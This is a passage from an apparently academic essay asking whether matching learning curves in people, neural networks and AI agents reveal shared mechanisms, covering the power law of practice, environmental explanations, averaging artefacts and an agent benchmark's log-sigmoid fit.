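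Bowers and colleagues' review covers networks up to 2022, and later ones may do better. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, found that, at the time, larger and more accurate networks were departing further from human strategies. This counts against the view that networks become more like people as they perform better, although Linsley and Serre think different training methods can produce good models of vision. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend the networks on other grounds, arguing that such flexible models give psychology a general framework that researchers can extend to study many abilities together. They may well be right, but a framework can be useful without being a correct account of how people see.

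### The aliens' boxes

A similar argument about language took place in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, where Futrell and Mahowald had proposed that linguists should learn from language models. The computational linguist Philip Resnik, one of the critics, asks us to imagine aliens who come to Earth and learn to produce language by reading all the text ever written. We can probe the boxes that do their thinking. He asks why anyone would expect what happens in the boxes to correspond to what happens in human heads.

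Resnik gives two reasons for doubt. First, different mechanisms do evolve for the same purpose. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins by echolocation. Second, he challenges the contravariance principle, the idea that hard tasks leave few solutions. He thinks language is hard partly because, unlike object recognition, it breaks down into very distinct subproblems. If so, evidence of convergence in vision may not carry over to language.

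Futrell and Mahowald reply that psycholinguists have exaggerated these divisions. They cite evidence that people process sound, grammar, meaning and context together, which would make language more like vision than Resnik allows. They also cite recent work relating details of the transformer design to models of working memory in reading. They admit that convergence may be possible in theory and still not happen.

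Their answer about sharks is that dolphin scientists would be lucky to have some to study, because they could learn which features of their own hunting are necessary for catching prey and which are peculiar to dolphins. This is a convincing reason to study language models. But the sharks would be useful whether or not they share a mechanism with dolphins, so their usefulness is no reason to think that a match shows a shared mechanism. Resnik asks what to expect before looking inside the systems, and the answer depends on how often systems that behave alike also work alike.

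The aliens, like language models, also learned from human writing, so some of their agreement with people would come from the text itself.

### From an invalid deduction to a probable conclusion

The main reply to the sceptics is that scientists usually infer mechanisms as the best available explanation of the data, which philosophers call abduction, and rarely deduce them. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a characteristic rash has affirmed the consequent, but is probably right because few other illnesses produce that rash.

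Guest and Martin acknowledge that abduction has the same logical form as the fallacy, and say that they are not recommending deductive rules for inductive problems. They argue that abduction works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and that research comparing networks with brains may not have any yet. They add that the premises of probabilistic arguments, like those of deductive ones, have to fit how the world works. This is true, but the probabilistic premise is much easier to satisfy, because a match only has to be more common with a shared mechanism than without one.

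So the sceptic must also claim that matches are common without shared mechanisms. Multiple realizability does not establish this. Da Pelo and colleagues are right that many internal organisations can produce the same outputs, but we can infer little from the number of possible mechanisms about how often training or evolution arrives at each. Clocks can also be built in many ways, yet it is reasonable to expect an old one on a church tower to have gears.

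Chunking, racing memories and shrinking errors suggest that a match may show only similar outputs. At most one of them can be the whole explanation of the human power law, so the others match it without sharing the mechanism. But they are a biased sample, because a theory that failed Logan's requirement was unlikely to survive. The three successes show that a theorist who wants a power law can get one. This weakens the evidence from a match when the modeller knew the law in advance, but less so when the model produced it without being designed to.

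Bowers and colleagues offer more direct evidence from vision. In one study, the researchers added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, with a position that gave away the category, and a network learned to classify by the patch. They then measured how different the network's responses were to each pair of images, did the same for recordings from monkeys' brain cells, and correlated the two sets of differences. The network scored about as well as networks trained on natural photographs, but only when the researchers had placed the patches so that the distances between them mirrored the differences between categories in the monkeys' recordings. The experiment shows that a match can occur without a shared mechanism, but not how often this happens by accident.

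Untrained networks are better evidence on that point because nobody set them up to match anything. They cannot identify images, yet Bowers and colleagues report that they often predict brain responses fairly well. Networks with very different designs also reach similar scores, so a decent score is easy to get. The informative measure is how much a trained network outscores an untrained one, and Cao and Yamins did find such a gap.

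Other comparisons are much harder to pass by accident. Two systems can both be right on 80% of images but wrong on different ones. Researchers therefore measured whether networks and people erred on the same images more often than their accuracy alone would produce, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was close to 0 for a range of networks, including one with among the highest behavioural scores on Brain-Score. It rose in networks trained on far larger collections of images, but for pictures reduced to their edges it was still only 0.17 among the ten leading models. The sceptics' claim that matches are easy to get is thus well supported for overall scores and plausible for average curves like the power law of practice. It has much less support for agreement on individual trials, which these networks seldom achieved.

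## The case that a match reflects the environment, not the learner

If average curves are as easy to match as the sceptics think, one possible reason is that people and learned models often have similar experience, and that this experience shapes the curve more than the learner does.

The idea owes much to Herbert Simon. "The Psychology of Thinking", a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996), opens with an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path looks complicated because the beach is, with pebbles to detour around and steep slopes to climb at an angle. Another small creature with the same home might take a very similar path, and so might a machine with a few simple rules for getting round obstacles. Simon proposes the same hypothesis about people, that their behaviour looks complex largely because their surroundings are.

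He limited the claim to thinking, and he counted what a person has stored in memory as part of the environment. The second condition is a large concession, because knowledge is most of what separates a chess master from a beginner. If knowledge belongs to the environment, little remains in the learner that could prove the hypothesis wrong.

Simon still thought that behaviour shows something about the system that produces it. Someone who watches a person solve a number puzzle may be able to infer the strategy, and the mistakes may show how much the person can hold in mind, but the observer is unlikely to learn anything specific about the nervous system. In another example, people have to discover which feature of a picture, such as colour or shape, defines a category. The best strategy rules out about half the remaining possibilities on each trial. People with about four seconds per picture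 need many more trials than this strategy requires, which Simon attributes to their small short-term memory. Well-adapted behaviour shows only "a few limiting properties" of the machinery, and people reveal those limits where they fall short of what the task allows. By this reasoning, a model that makes the same unnecessary errors as people is better evidence of a shared principle than one that improves at the same pace.

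### Human memory and the statistics of use

Anderson and Schooler measured the environment directly in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991). People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly along a power function of time, and Anderson and Schooler asked whether the need for a piece of information falls off in the same way. A reader who sees a name in a headline, for example, needs to recall who the person is. They analysed 730 days of *New York Times* headlines, a collection of speech to children, and nearly five years of Anderson's email, in which they tracked senders instead of words. They used each item's record over 100 days, or 100 utterances for the speech, to calculate the chance that it would appear in the next one.

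An item's odds of appearing fell as a power function of the time since it last appeared. The exponents were 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for email, so a tenfold longer absence cut the odds to less than a fifth of what they had been. The chance of appearing also rose in proportion to past use, so a word that had been in the headlines on 20 of the last 100 days had about a 20% chance of being there the next day.

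The power law of practice follows if the mind considers memories in order of how likely it is to need them. The time to reach a memory is then proportional to the number ahead of it. In many collections, including words ranked by frequency and firms ranked by size, a few items score very high and most score very low, and doubling a cutoff score often leaves about half as many items above it. If memories are like this, doubling the practice roughly doubles the odds that a memory is needed, which halves the number ahead of it and so halves the response time. The result is a power law with an exponent of about −1, and collections with a different spread give different exponents. Anderson and Schooler describe the search as one memory at a time but prefer a parallel process, and they say the analysis does not commit them to any mechanism.

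They also found that the headlines matched a subtler feature of human memory. People who study something twice do better on a test soon afterwards if the two sessions were close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions were far apart. Words that had appeared in exactly two headlines showed the same reversal. A match on this reversal is less likely to be a coincidence than a match on a curve that falls steeply and then flattens.

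The agreement is looser in other respects, because the theory predicts the form of the memory curves but not their exponents, which can be far apart. When Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory in the 1880s, the time he saved in relearning a list fell with an exponent of only 0.126, so a tenfold increase in delay reduced the saving by about a quarter. Anderson and Schooler believe that memory has its structure because the environment has its structure, but they acknowledge that one could still regard the resemblance as an accident.

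### One learner, two curves

Novikov reduces the learner to almost nothing. Situations come up at random, and situation k has probability p_k on every trial. The learner masters a situation the first time it meets it and never forgets it. The chance that situation k has not come up in D trials is (1 − p_k)^D, since it has to be absent every time. The gap matters only if that situation comes up next, which has probability p_k. Multiplying the two and adding over all the situations gives the unmastered fraction, the chance that the next trial brings something the learner has not mastered:

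x(D) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^D

Suppose there are 100 equally likely situations. Every term in the sum is then the same, so x(D) = 0.99^D. The unmastered fraction is about 0.37 after 100 trials and 0.02 after 400. This curve is exponential, so every further 100 trials remove about 63% of what is left.

Now suppose instead that there is no end to the situations and that their frequencies are proportional to 1/k². The commonest takes up about 61% of trials, the next a quarter as many, and the next a ninth as many. After 100 trials the learner has typically met the first seven or eight, which are the ones it could expect to see at least once. The situations beyond number k make up roughly 0.61/k of all trials, so the learner has to get through twice as many situations to halve the unmastered fraction. But a situation twice as far down the list is four times as rare, so this takes four times as many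 trials. Halving the remainder with every fourfold increase in practice is a power law with an exponent of 1/2. The full calculation gives

x(D) ≈ 0.69·D^(−1/2)

which is about 0.07 after 100 trials and 0.035 after 400. More generally, frequencies proportional to 1/k^(1+β) give an exponent of β/(1 + β).

The result carries over to response times. If a familiar situation takes one second and an unfamiliar one takes three, the average is 1 + 2·x(D) seconds, which has the same form as the power law of practice. The average is 1.14 seconds after 100 trials and 1.07 after 400. If the same learner instead faced 100 equally likely situations, the averages would be 1.73 and 1.04 seconds.

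### The same formula in machine learning

The error of a neural network often falls as a power function of the amount of training data, a regularity called a scaling law. In 2021 Hutter explained it with a model in which each example has a single feature, and the network gets the example right if the feature appeared in training. The expected error is Novikov's sum, with the same exponent. In 2023 Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model, in which a network learns separate abilities, starting with those the training data require most often. Novikov derives his version from work on debugging, assembly and repair, and he treats the agreement as independent confirmation that learning is alike in natural and artificial systems. But anyone who assumes that learners master things on first contact will arrive at this sum, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence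 for the assumption.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, object that memorising what appeared in training cannot explain how networks improve on unseen examples. They built artificial data from a hierarchy of rules, somewhat like a grammar. A label expands into a few symbols, each of which expands into more, and the network receives only the bottom row.

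In one task the network had to recover the label. When all rules were equally common, the error stayed high until the network had enough examples and then dropped, giving an S-shaped curve. When a few rules were common and many were rare, the error eventually fell as a power function with Hutter's exponent. This agrees with the frequency account, although the power law appeared only after a long initial phase whose length depended on the hierarchy.

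In the other task the network had to predict the last symbol from the ones before it, much as a language model does. For this task the theory predicts a power law even when all the rules are equally common, and the exponent depends on the hierarchy. Making some rules rarer changes only the local details of the curve. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore consider the hierarchical structure of language a prime candidate for explaining the scaling laws of large language models. They used different network designs for the two tasks, but in their theory the difference between the curves comes from the tasks.

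Novikov's broad claim is consistent with this result, because a hierarchy of rules is a property of the data and therefore of the environment. But his formula does not hold in general, since equal frequencies do not always give an exponential curve and unequal frequencies do not always determine the exponent.

### What the curve can say about the learner

Rare situations are only one way to get a power law. A network's error can also consist of many parts that each shrink exponentially, some quickly and some slowly, so that the total falls as a power function. Averaging over people who learn exponentially at different rates can also produce a power law. Novikov considers the curves from these three mechanisms practically indistinguishable, and concludes that it is "methodologically incorrect" to infer a system's internal mechanisms from its learning curve.

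One of his own examples counts against his broader claim that the curve depends more on the environment than on the learner. He keeps all the situations equally likely and varies how readily the learner masters a new one. If this readiness is constant, the curve is exponential. If it grows in proportion to what the learner already knows, the curve is S-shaped. If it shrinks as a power of what is left to learn, the curve is a power law.

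For instance, suppose that there are 100 equally likely situations and that the chance of mastering a new one when the learner meets it is the square of the unmastered fraction. The unmastered fraction is then about 0.07 after 10,000 trials and 0.035 after 40,000, so it halves with each fourfold increase in practice, as it does for the simple learner with frequencies of 1/k². A power law may therefore come from an uneven environment or from a learner that becomes harder to teach. We cannot tell which from the curve alone, so Novikov is right about the limits of inference, but those limits also apply to inferences about the environment.

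Changing the environment does separate the two learners. After 400 trials on 100 equally likely situations, the simple learner has 2% left to master and the other has about 33%. Novikov acknowledges this by saying that his conclusion holds in the absence of additional information. He suggests that machine learning could provide that information, since experimenters can vary a network's environment as they like.

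His model also fits the standard examples of practice poorly. The law often describes a person who repeats one task, and in the model that person would master it on the first trial and never improve again. The Stroop network practised on a handful of colours, with no long tail of rare ones, and still produced a power law. In the task with ten lights, if the 1,023 combinations are equally likely, the simple learner would have met more than 99% of them within 5,000 trials, but people kept getting faster for more than 75,000. One could defend the model by saying that a task has many hidden parts, some of them rarely needed, or that a learner needs many encounters with a situation to master it. Either may be true, but the first defence requires identifying the parts, and the second requires explaining how a learner improves with each encounter, which is a question about the learner.

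Novikov acknowledges that his model leaves out transfer, interference and generalization, because it treats each situation as either mastered or not. Learning 7 + 5 helps with 17 + 5, and a learner that generalizes in this way will have mastered some situations before it meets them. How far it generalizes affects how fast its learning curve falls, so two learners with the same experience can have different curves. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues had people and networks learn one rule-based task and then another. When the two tasks were similar, both people and networks benefited more from the first, but then did worse when they returned to it. In the networks, this happened because they reused earlier representations. A theory without transfer cannot explain this match by how often situations occur, although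 similar tasks may still explain part of it.

### Is a shared environment a shared principle?

Defenders of the convergence view can accept much of this argument. If a person and a network improve in the same way because they face the same distribution of situations, they are solving the same problem, and that is a shared principle at Marr's computational level. Anderson and Schooler could make a claim of this kind, that "whatever memory is doing parallels a correct statistical inference", without knowing how memory does it.

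The reply is correct, but it establishes little in many experiments. A researcher who gives a person and a network the same list to practise already knows that they share a problem, so a match adds nothing to that knowledge. Showing that both have found a good solution would be more interesting. A power law is not evidence of that, because Novikov's learner produces one by keeping everything it meets and ranking nothing. Human memory has to make some things easier to reach than others, and Anderson and Schooler claim that it ranks them well.

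That claim could be shown to be false, which is a strength. Simon had objected that an earlier version of the theory got its predictions from extra assumptions about the environment, and the headlines and emails were counted partly in response. A follow-up, *Recency and Context*, tested the theory's assumption that how recently a memory was used and the present context are independent clues to whether it will be needed. The results of four behavioural experiments were inconsistent with that assumption.

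A single match between curves is not enough to show that two systems are both adapted to an environment, because an adapted system should change when the environment does. This matters most for language models, which may reproduce a human memory curve because words recur in their training text much as they do in headlines.

### Changing the frequencies

Psychologists have changed the environment to see how human memory responds. In *Need probability affects retention* (Anderson, Tweney and colleagues, 1997, led by a different Anderson), people memorised three numbers and then read other numbers aloud for between 1 and 16 seconds. They then either recalled the first three or saw a message that there was no test. For some people the chance of a test rose from 29% after the shortest delay to 100% after the longest, and for others it fell from 100% to 29%. People forgot more slowly when long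 delays usually led to a test. A second experiment compared a constant chance with a falling one, and the difference appeared only late in the session, perhaps because people needed time to learn the odds.

Even so, recall fell roughly as a power function under every schedule, including the one in which the need for the numbers rose with time. Anderson and colleagues concluded that memory adapts to the environment only within the bounds of the power law. An advocate of the environmental view could reasonably reply that a half-hour session can't undo the habits of a lifetime. But then the relevant environment is one that no experimenter controls, which makes the view difficult to test in people.

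The environmental view is easier to test in networks than in people, because the experimenter controls everything a network encounters. *Catastrophic interference in neural network models* describes networks that learned a series of logical functions, while functions they had already mastered reappeared less and less often, following a power law like the one in the headlines. With no special mechanism added, their learning curves followed the power law of practice, earlier training helped with new tasks, and they showed less of the forgetting that is usually a serious problem for networks that learn tasks in sequence. The environmental view predicts these results, but they still need to be compared with people's performance under the same schedule.

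Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, varied how unevenly the training examples were distributed for both people and transformers. On each trial a person saw a picture in the middle of a ring of seven pictures and seven digits. The ring contained a copy of the middle picture, and the right answer was always the digit three steps clockwise from the copy. People were not told the rule, so they could either discover it or memorise the digit that went with each picture. The frequency of the kth picture was proportional to 1/k^α, with α set to 0, 1, 2 or 4 in different groups. At α = 0 all the pictures were equally common, and at α = 4 one picture took up most of the trials.

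By the end of training, all the groups of people did about equally well, averaging 86%, so their scores didn't show which strategy they had used. The difference appeared in tests with new pictures, where only the rule works, and in tests with familiar pictures in an unfamiliar ring, where only memory works. Guessing gives about 10%.

| Test | Learner | Pictures equally common (α = 0) | One picture dominant (α = 4) |
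|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | People | 86% | 17% |
| Rule | Transformers | about 100% | about 10% |
| Memory | People | 7% | 97% |
| Memory | Transformers | about 10% | about 100% |

People and transformers both switched strategy at an α of about 1. Given a mixture of evenly and unevenly distributed pictures, 34% of people and 62% of transformers learned both strategies. The same change in the environment therefore affected both in much the same way.

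The match depended on the learner as well as the environment. A plain feed-forward network and a recurrent network received the same training, and neither learned the rule under any of the distributions. The match therefore depends on something that transformers have and those networks lack, which raises its value as evidence.

The order of the pictures also mattered. People were better at the rule when varied pictures came first and repetitive ones later than when the order was reversed, and their memory for the pictures was no worse. The researchers had predicted this for people before collecting the data. The transformers lost whichever strategy they had learned first. So the transformers match people in the effect of how often things come up, but not in the effect of their order.

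Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield measured strategies rather than practice curves, but their design would also work for the power law of practice. Researchers could have people and networks learn arbitrary pairs, so that learning one pair doesn't help with another, and vary only how often each pair appears. Novikov's simple learner would produce an exponential curve when the pairs are equally common, a power law with an exponent of 1/2 when the kth most common pair has a frequency proportional to 1/k², and one with an exponent of 1/3 when that frequency is proportional to 1/k^1.5. The experiment would need many trials, because the shapes are hard to tell apart over a short range. Researchers should also fit each person's curve separately, because the average across people can follow a power law even when no individual's curve does.

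Novikov also derives a more surprising prediction, that which of two training mixes is better depends on the amount of training. Suppose a learner will later face four situations with frequencies of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. After five training trials, a learner trained at those frequencies should be ready for 83% of what it meets, compared with 76% for one trained on all four equally. After twenty trials, the equally trained learner should be ahead, at 99.7% compared with 97.6%, because the other has often still not met the rarest situation. If people and networks both showed this reversal at about the same point, it would be hard to attribute the match to the choice of a flexible curve.

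If the curves of people and networks both change as predicted, the original match came from the environment and is evidence only that they face the same problem. If only one changes, the environment produced one curve and the learner produced the other, and the match was a coincidence. If both still follow a power law when everything is equally common, the frequencies cannot be responsible, and a shared algorithm becomes more plausible. The ten lights and the Stroop network point towards this last outcome, but the evidence from the lights counts only if individual people, and not just averages over them, improve along a power law.

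## Is the power law of practice true of individual people?

Most of the evidence for the power law of practice comes from averages. Psychologists gave a task to a group, averaged the response times at each stage of practice and fitted a curve to the result. But an average curve can have a shape that no individual's curve has, and psychologists who have fitted a curve to each person separately have mostly found a different one. If they are right, a model that follows the power law matches group averages and may have little in common with any one learner.

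### Two equations for practice

The main alternative to the power function is the exponential. In both equations, T is the response time, N the number of practice trials, A the time that practice cannot remove, B the time that it can, and r the learning rate.

power: T = A + B·N^(−r)

exponential: T = A + B·e^(−rN)

The power and exponential curves both drop steeply and then flatten, so they are hard to tell apart by eye. They differ in the relative learning rate, which is the current speed of improvement divided by the improvement still available. For the power function, the speed is r·B·N^(−r−1) and the remaining improvement is B·N^(−r), so the relative rate is r/N, which falls with practice. For the exponential, the speed is r·B·e^(−rN) and the remaining improvement is B·e^(−rN), so the relative rate is r at every stage of practice.

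A power-law learner with r = 0.5 makes about 5% of its remaining possible improvement on the tenth trial and about 0.5% on the hundredth, while an exponential learner with r = 0.05 makes about 5% on both. The power-law learner therefore gets worse at learning as it practices. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Refining the Law of Practice* that this could happen if several learning processes run at different speeds, because only the slow ones are left once the quick ones have finished.

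The difference between a power law and an exponential curve affects how to interpret the Stroop network, whose connections change in proportion to the remaining error. If this rule alone determined learning, and response time fell in proportion to the error, each round of training would remove the same share of the remaining error and the curve would be exponential. The network's power law must therefore come partly from other features of its design, most obviously the way each unit's response levels off near its limits.

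### The 1981 survey and its critics

The power law of practice came to be regarded as a law largely because of one survey. Newell and Rosenbloom's chapter in Anderson's collection *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981) reviewed 15 experiments on motor skills, simple decisions about perception and memory, complex routines, and problem solving. They averaged each data set over its participants, and the power function fitted better than the exponential in all 15. The regularity impressed other psychologists, who treated it as a requirement for several theories of skill, including Logan's racing memories and the Stroop network.

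Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort challenged the power law of practice in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000). They collected 40 data sets from 24 experiments, containing 7,910 learning series from 475 people. Each series covered one person's practice in one condition, sometimes on a single item. An exponential function fitted better than a power function in every unaveraged data set, and in more than 80% of individual cases. When they averaged the same data, the power function's fit improved relative to the exponential's.

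There were two reasons to doubt this result. The exponential might have won because it is the more flexible of the two equations, able to bend towards a wider range of data. And if people improve slowly at the start, before they speed up, the power function is at a particular disadvantage because it drops fastest at the beginning. Evans and colleagues set out to deal with both. They reanalysed 17 of the data sets with a criterion that estimates how well each equation would predict data it had not seen, which penalises an equation for being too flexible. They also added a delay, τ, to each equation. The delayed exponential is

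T = A + B·(τ + 1) / (τ + e^(rN))

and the delayed power function has N^r in place of e^(rN). When τ is 0, both reduce to the ordinary versions.

The delayed exponential came first in 11 of the 17 data sets, the plain exponential in 4, and the plain power function in none. The delayed power function came first in 2, both on mental arithmetic, and one of those was nearly a tie. In the delayed exponential, the relative learning rate starts at r/(τ + 1) and rises towards r. With r = 0.1 and τ = 4, for example, a learner makes about 2% of the remaining improvement per trial at first and nearly 10% later. So in most of these tasks people seem to become better at learning with practice, at least for a while, whereas the power law implies that they become steadily worse at it.

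The power function also gave odd estimates for particular people. For one participant who practised a complex sequence of key presses, the fitted exponential estimated a typical time of 6.3 seconds on the first trial and 1.71 seconds after extensive practice. The fitted power function estimated 15.9 seconds and 0.11 seconds, and 0.11 seconds is too short for anyone to type a complex sequence.

*Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) is not an independent confirmation, because Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort wrote it with one co-author and reanalysed data they had used before. It does remove the two most obvious defences of the power law. The paper concludes that there would "seem to be no reason" to keep using power functions for practice. That conclusion is too strong for mental arithmetic, but it fits the rest of the evidence from laboratory tasks.

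### How averaging makes a power curve

Suppose two people practise a task, and practice can save each of them at most one second. Both learn exponentially, one at a rate of 0.5 and the other at a rate of 0.05. The table shows how much of that second each still has to gain, and what a psychologist would find from their average alone.

| Trials | Fast learner | Slow learner | Average | Relative rate of the average |
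|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.275 |
| 5 | 8% | 78% | 43% | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 61% | 31% | 0.055 |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 37% | 18% | 0.050 |

Each person's learning rate stays constant, but the rate of the average falls from 0.275 towards 0.05. Both people contribute to the improvement at first, but after ten trials the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, so nearly all the improvement comes from the slow one. The psychologist therefore sees a learning rate that seems to fall with practice, as the power law requires.

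With only two people the rate stops falling at 0.05, so the average is not a true power function. It becomes one if there are many people and their rates are spread out in the right way. Suppose the rates R follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that are always positive and have a long upper tail, with shape a and scale b. The mean rate is then a·b. Someone with rate R has e^(−RN) of the improvement left after N trials, and the average over everyone is

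∫ from 0 to ∞ of e^(−RN) · R^(a−1)·e^(−R/b) / (Γ(a)·b^a) dR

Here Γ(a) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The two exponentials combine into e^(−R(N + 1/b)), and the integral of R^(a−1) times that is Γ(a) / (N + 1/b)^a. Dividing by Γ(a)·b^a leaves

average remaining improvement = (1 + bN)^(−a)

This is exactly a power function, although everyone in the group learns exponentially. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the mean rate is 0.1. The group still has half its improvement to make after 15 trials and a quarter after 75. A single person who learned at the mean rate would have 22% left to make after 15 trials and less than 0.1% after 75.

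The formula is also easy to misread. Apart from a constant multiplier, it equals (N + 1/b)^(−a). Newell and Rosenbloom had proposed an equation of that kind, in which the number added to N stands for practice before the experiment. A researcher who fitted their equation to this group would conclude that its members had arrived with five trials' worth of practice, when they had none. The five comes only from the spread of their learning rates.

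The artefact also appears in real data. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes an experiment on the sense of balance. When the researchers fitted each person separately, the power function's error was on average 31% greater than the exponential's, but the difference was negligible when they fitted one curve to all 921 data points.

Averaging over items can distort a learning curve, just as averaging over people can. One person's curve is usually an average over many items, some easier to learn than others, which is why Evans and colleagues treated different test items as different conditions. In the ten-lights task, each of the 1,023 combinations comes up only about 73 times in 75,000 trials, so even one person's curve has to be averaged over combinations to be smooth. If people master some combinations quickly and others slowly, that average will lean towards a power function.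 The long power-law curve from this task is therefore poor evidence about how a person learns any one combination.

Kornell and Bjork (2025), in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, make a similar point about memory. Suppose the strengths of a person's memories follow a bell curve, and every memory weakens at the same constant rate. The person can recall only memories above some threshold. If the average memory starts two standard deviations above the threshold and weakens by one a day, the person recalls about 98% on the first day, then 84%, 50%, 16% and 2%. The percentage falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even though every memory weakens at a constant rate.

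Researchers still fit power functions to group data. *Visual Perceptual Learning of Form–Motion Integration* compares linear, power and exponential curves over eight training sessions. The power function fits best, but the thresholds are averaged over participants. *Impaired instance acquisition as a cause of the comorbidity of learning disorders* describes power functions fitted to the median times of two groups, one with learning disorders and one without. Such a curve can summarize a group well, but it is misleading to read its exponent as an individual's learning rate.

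### Steps in individual curves

Both equations assume that people improve smoothly, but individuals often don't. In a hypothetical group, each person takes three seconds per trial until they find a trick, and one second from then on. If everyone has a 5% chance of finding the trick on each trial, the group's average after N trials is 1 + 2·0.95^N seconds. The average follows a smooth exponential curve, though each person improves in a single jump.

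To find such jumps in real data, researchers need long records from many people. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, used 25,280 learning curves from 22,460 users of Lumosity, an online service for training mental skills. Each curve contained 500 scores on one of four tasks, such as judging whether a symbol matched the previous one. For every task, a single power function fitted the average curve with an R² above 0.99. They fitted the individual curves with several power functions joined end to end, and most often needed two or three.

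Performance dropped immediately at 78% of the joins between curves, and at more than 80% the new curve overtook the old one within 50 further plays. Donner and Hardy interpret this as the person switching from a familiar strategy to one that is worse at first but eventually better. They could not observe the strategies, so this is an inference from the scores.

The method sometimes finds steps that aren't there. When Donner and Hardy tried it on simulated curves made of a single piece, it split about 18% of them, which is too few to explain why splits were so common in the real data. Allowing steps also improved the fit only moderately. After removing estimated measurement noise, a single power function explained 86% of the variance and the stepped version explained 91%.

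Steps also appear in slower learning. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) found that the power law was only a first approximation to long-term learning on a simple assembly task. Performance showed slumps and breakthroughs, and the paper attributes one slump to a mismatch between the person's level of skill and the surroundings in which they were using it. People may also create steps by moving on to harder versions of a task. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (Lu, Marghetis and Yang, 2022) presents a model in which the difficulty rises each time the learner's skill nearly matches it. Performance then levels off, dips and jumps above its old level without any change of strategy.

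No equation tried so far adequately describes some individual records. Evans and colleagues also analysed an experiment by Rickard in which people checked sums made of letters, such as whether F + 9 = O. Sharp transitions appeared in 71% of the practice series, and in about half of all the series people sometimes went back to the slow method after finding the fast one. The delayed exponential fit these data better than the other equations did, but Evans and colleagues don't think it explains them adequately.

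### What the models were matching

The Stroop network was a single simulated learner, but its power curve matched a law that psychologists had established mainly by averaging over people. If most individuals follow a delayed exponential or improve in steps, then the network resembles the average of a group rather than most of its members. The same is true of the program that learned by chunking.

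The version of the network that had to learn both layers of connections from scratch may have learned more like a person, because it started slowly and then improved in bursts. Evans and colleagues found a slow start in 13 of their 17 data sets, and Donner and Hardy found bursts in many of their individuals. The resemblance is weak evidence, because networks often start slowly when they have to build internal representations, and people who have just read the instructions may be slow for other reasons. Still, whether a model looks human depends on the human result it is compared with.

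The findings are somewhat less of a problem for Logan's theory, because it allows for a slow start. He proposes that a person first works out each answer step by step, and that memory takes over only once recalling the answer is faster. The delayed power function matches that description, but an exponential still fit better in 15 of the 17 data sets. Evans and colleagues conclude that theories built on the power law need re-evaluation. Anderson and Schooler's argument from the environment has the same problem, since it derives a power function for practice. Their evidence from headlines and emails also pools many words and senders, so those curves could have come from a mixture of items that each fade exponentially.

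Averaging weakens the evidence for a shared principle mainly by making a model more likely to match human performance without one. Differences in learning rate are enough to produce an average curve that looks like a power law, and such differences exist in any group of people, any collection of items, and any model whose performance is the sum of many skills learned at different speeds.

### One smooth curve from 134 jagged ones

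A recent result about AI agents shows how far this can go. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) is a set of 134 long tasks in areas such as software engineering, science, formal mathematics and games. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours, submits attempts and gets feedback. The researchers ran five agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three times on each task, and averaged the best score so far over all the tasks. The averages followed what they call a log-sigmoid law:

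S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half the ceiling, and β is the steepness of the rise. The mean R² was 0.998.

This curve is closely related to the human ones. If τ stands for t_mid^β, the part of the ceiling that the agent has yet to reach is

S_max − S(t) = S_max·τ / (τ + t^β)

Apart from a constant multiplier, that is the delayed power function, with hours in place of trials. But the delayed power function performed best in only two of the 17 data sets that Evans and colleagues fitted person by person, so this match doesn't show that agents learn as people do.

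ByteDance's researchers report that some single-task curves rise smoothly, while others have long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and irregular setbacks. In one run, an agent tried to reconstruct the first published detection of gravitational waves from the raw data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score appreciably, and the score climbed from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps. The law fits steadily better as the researchers average over more tasks, and they describe it as a regularity of the whole population of tasks.

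They explain it with a theory in which each task consists of many small units of score, and each unit the agent unlocks helps to unlock others. Progress is then fastest when about half the units are unlocked. If many tasks behave this way, with similar speeds and midpoints, their average is a log-sigmoid. The researchers say the law can fail where tasks have bottlenecks or differ too much in speed or midpoint.

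The average would look the same even if the agent never improved gradually within a task. Suppose the agent solves each task in one jump, with no partial progress, and the tasks differ only in when the jump comes. If t_mid is 2 hours and β is 1, the formula puts half the jumps within 2 hours, two thirds within 4 and about 86% within 12. The average score then follows the log-sigmoid exactly, because it is the fraction of tasks solved so far. The theory requires the midpoints of the individual tasks to lie close together, whereas in the jump account the spread of the midpoints produces the curve.

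The high R² is little help in choosing between them. A best-so-far score can only rise, and an average of hundreds of rising curves is bound to be smooth. Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors between 0.398 and 0.404 points on a 100-point scale, against 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. The researchers also fitted the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest with an error below one point, but this was a fairly easy test because the agents gained only between 2 and 4.5 points from the sixth hour to the twelfth.

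Part of the rise may not be learning either. On 17 tasks, the researchers compared one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs that shared no memory. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the separate runs scored 36.1, which is good evidence that the agent used its experience. But an agent that forgot everything every two hours would still have produced a rising curve, and it would have reached 36.1.

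### What can still be said for the law

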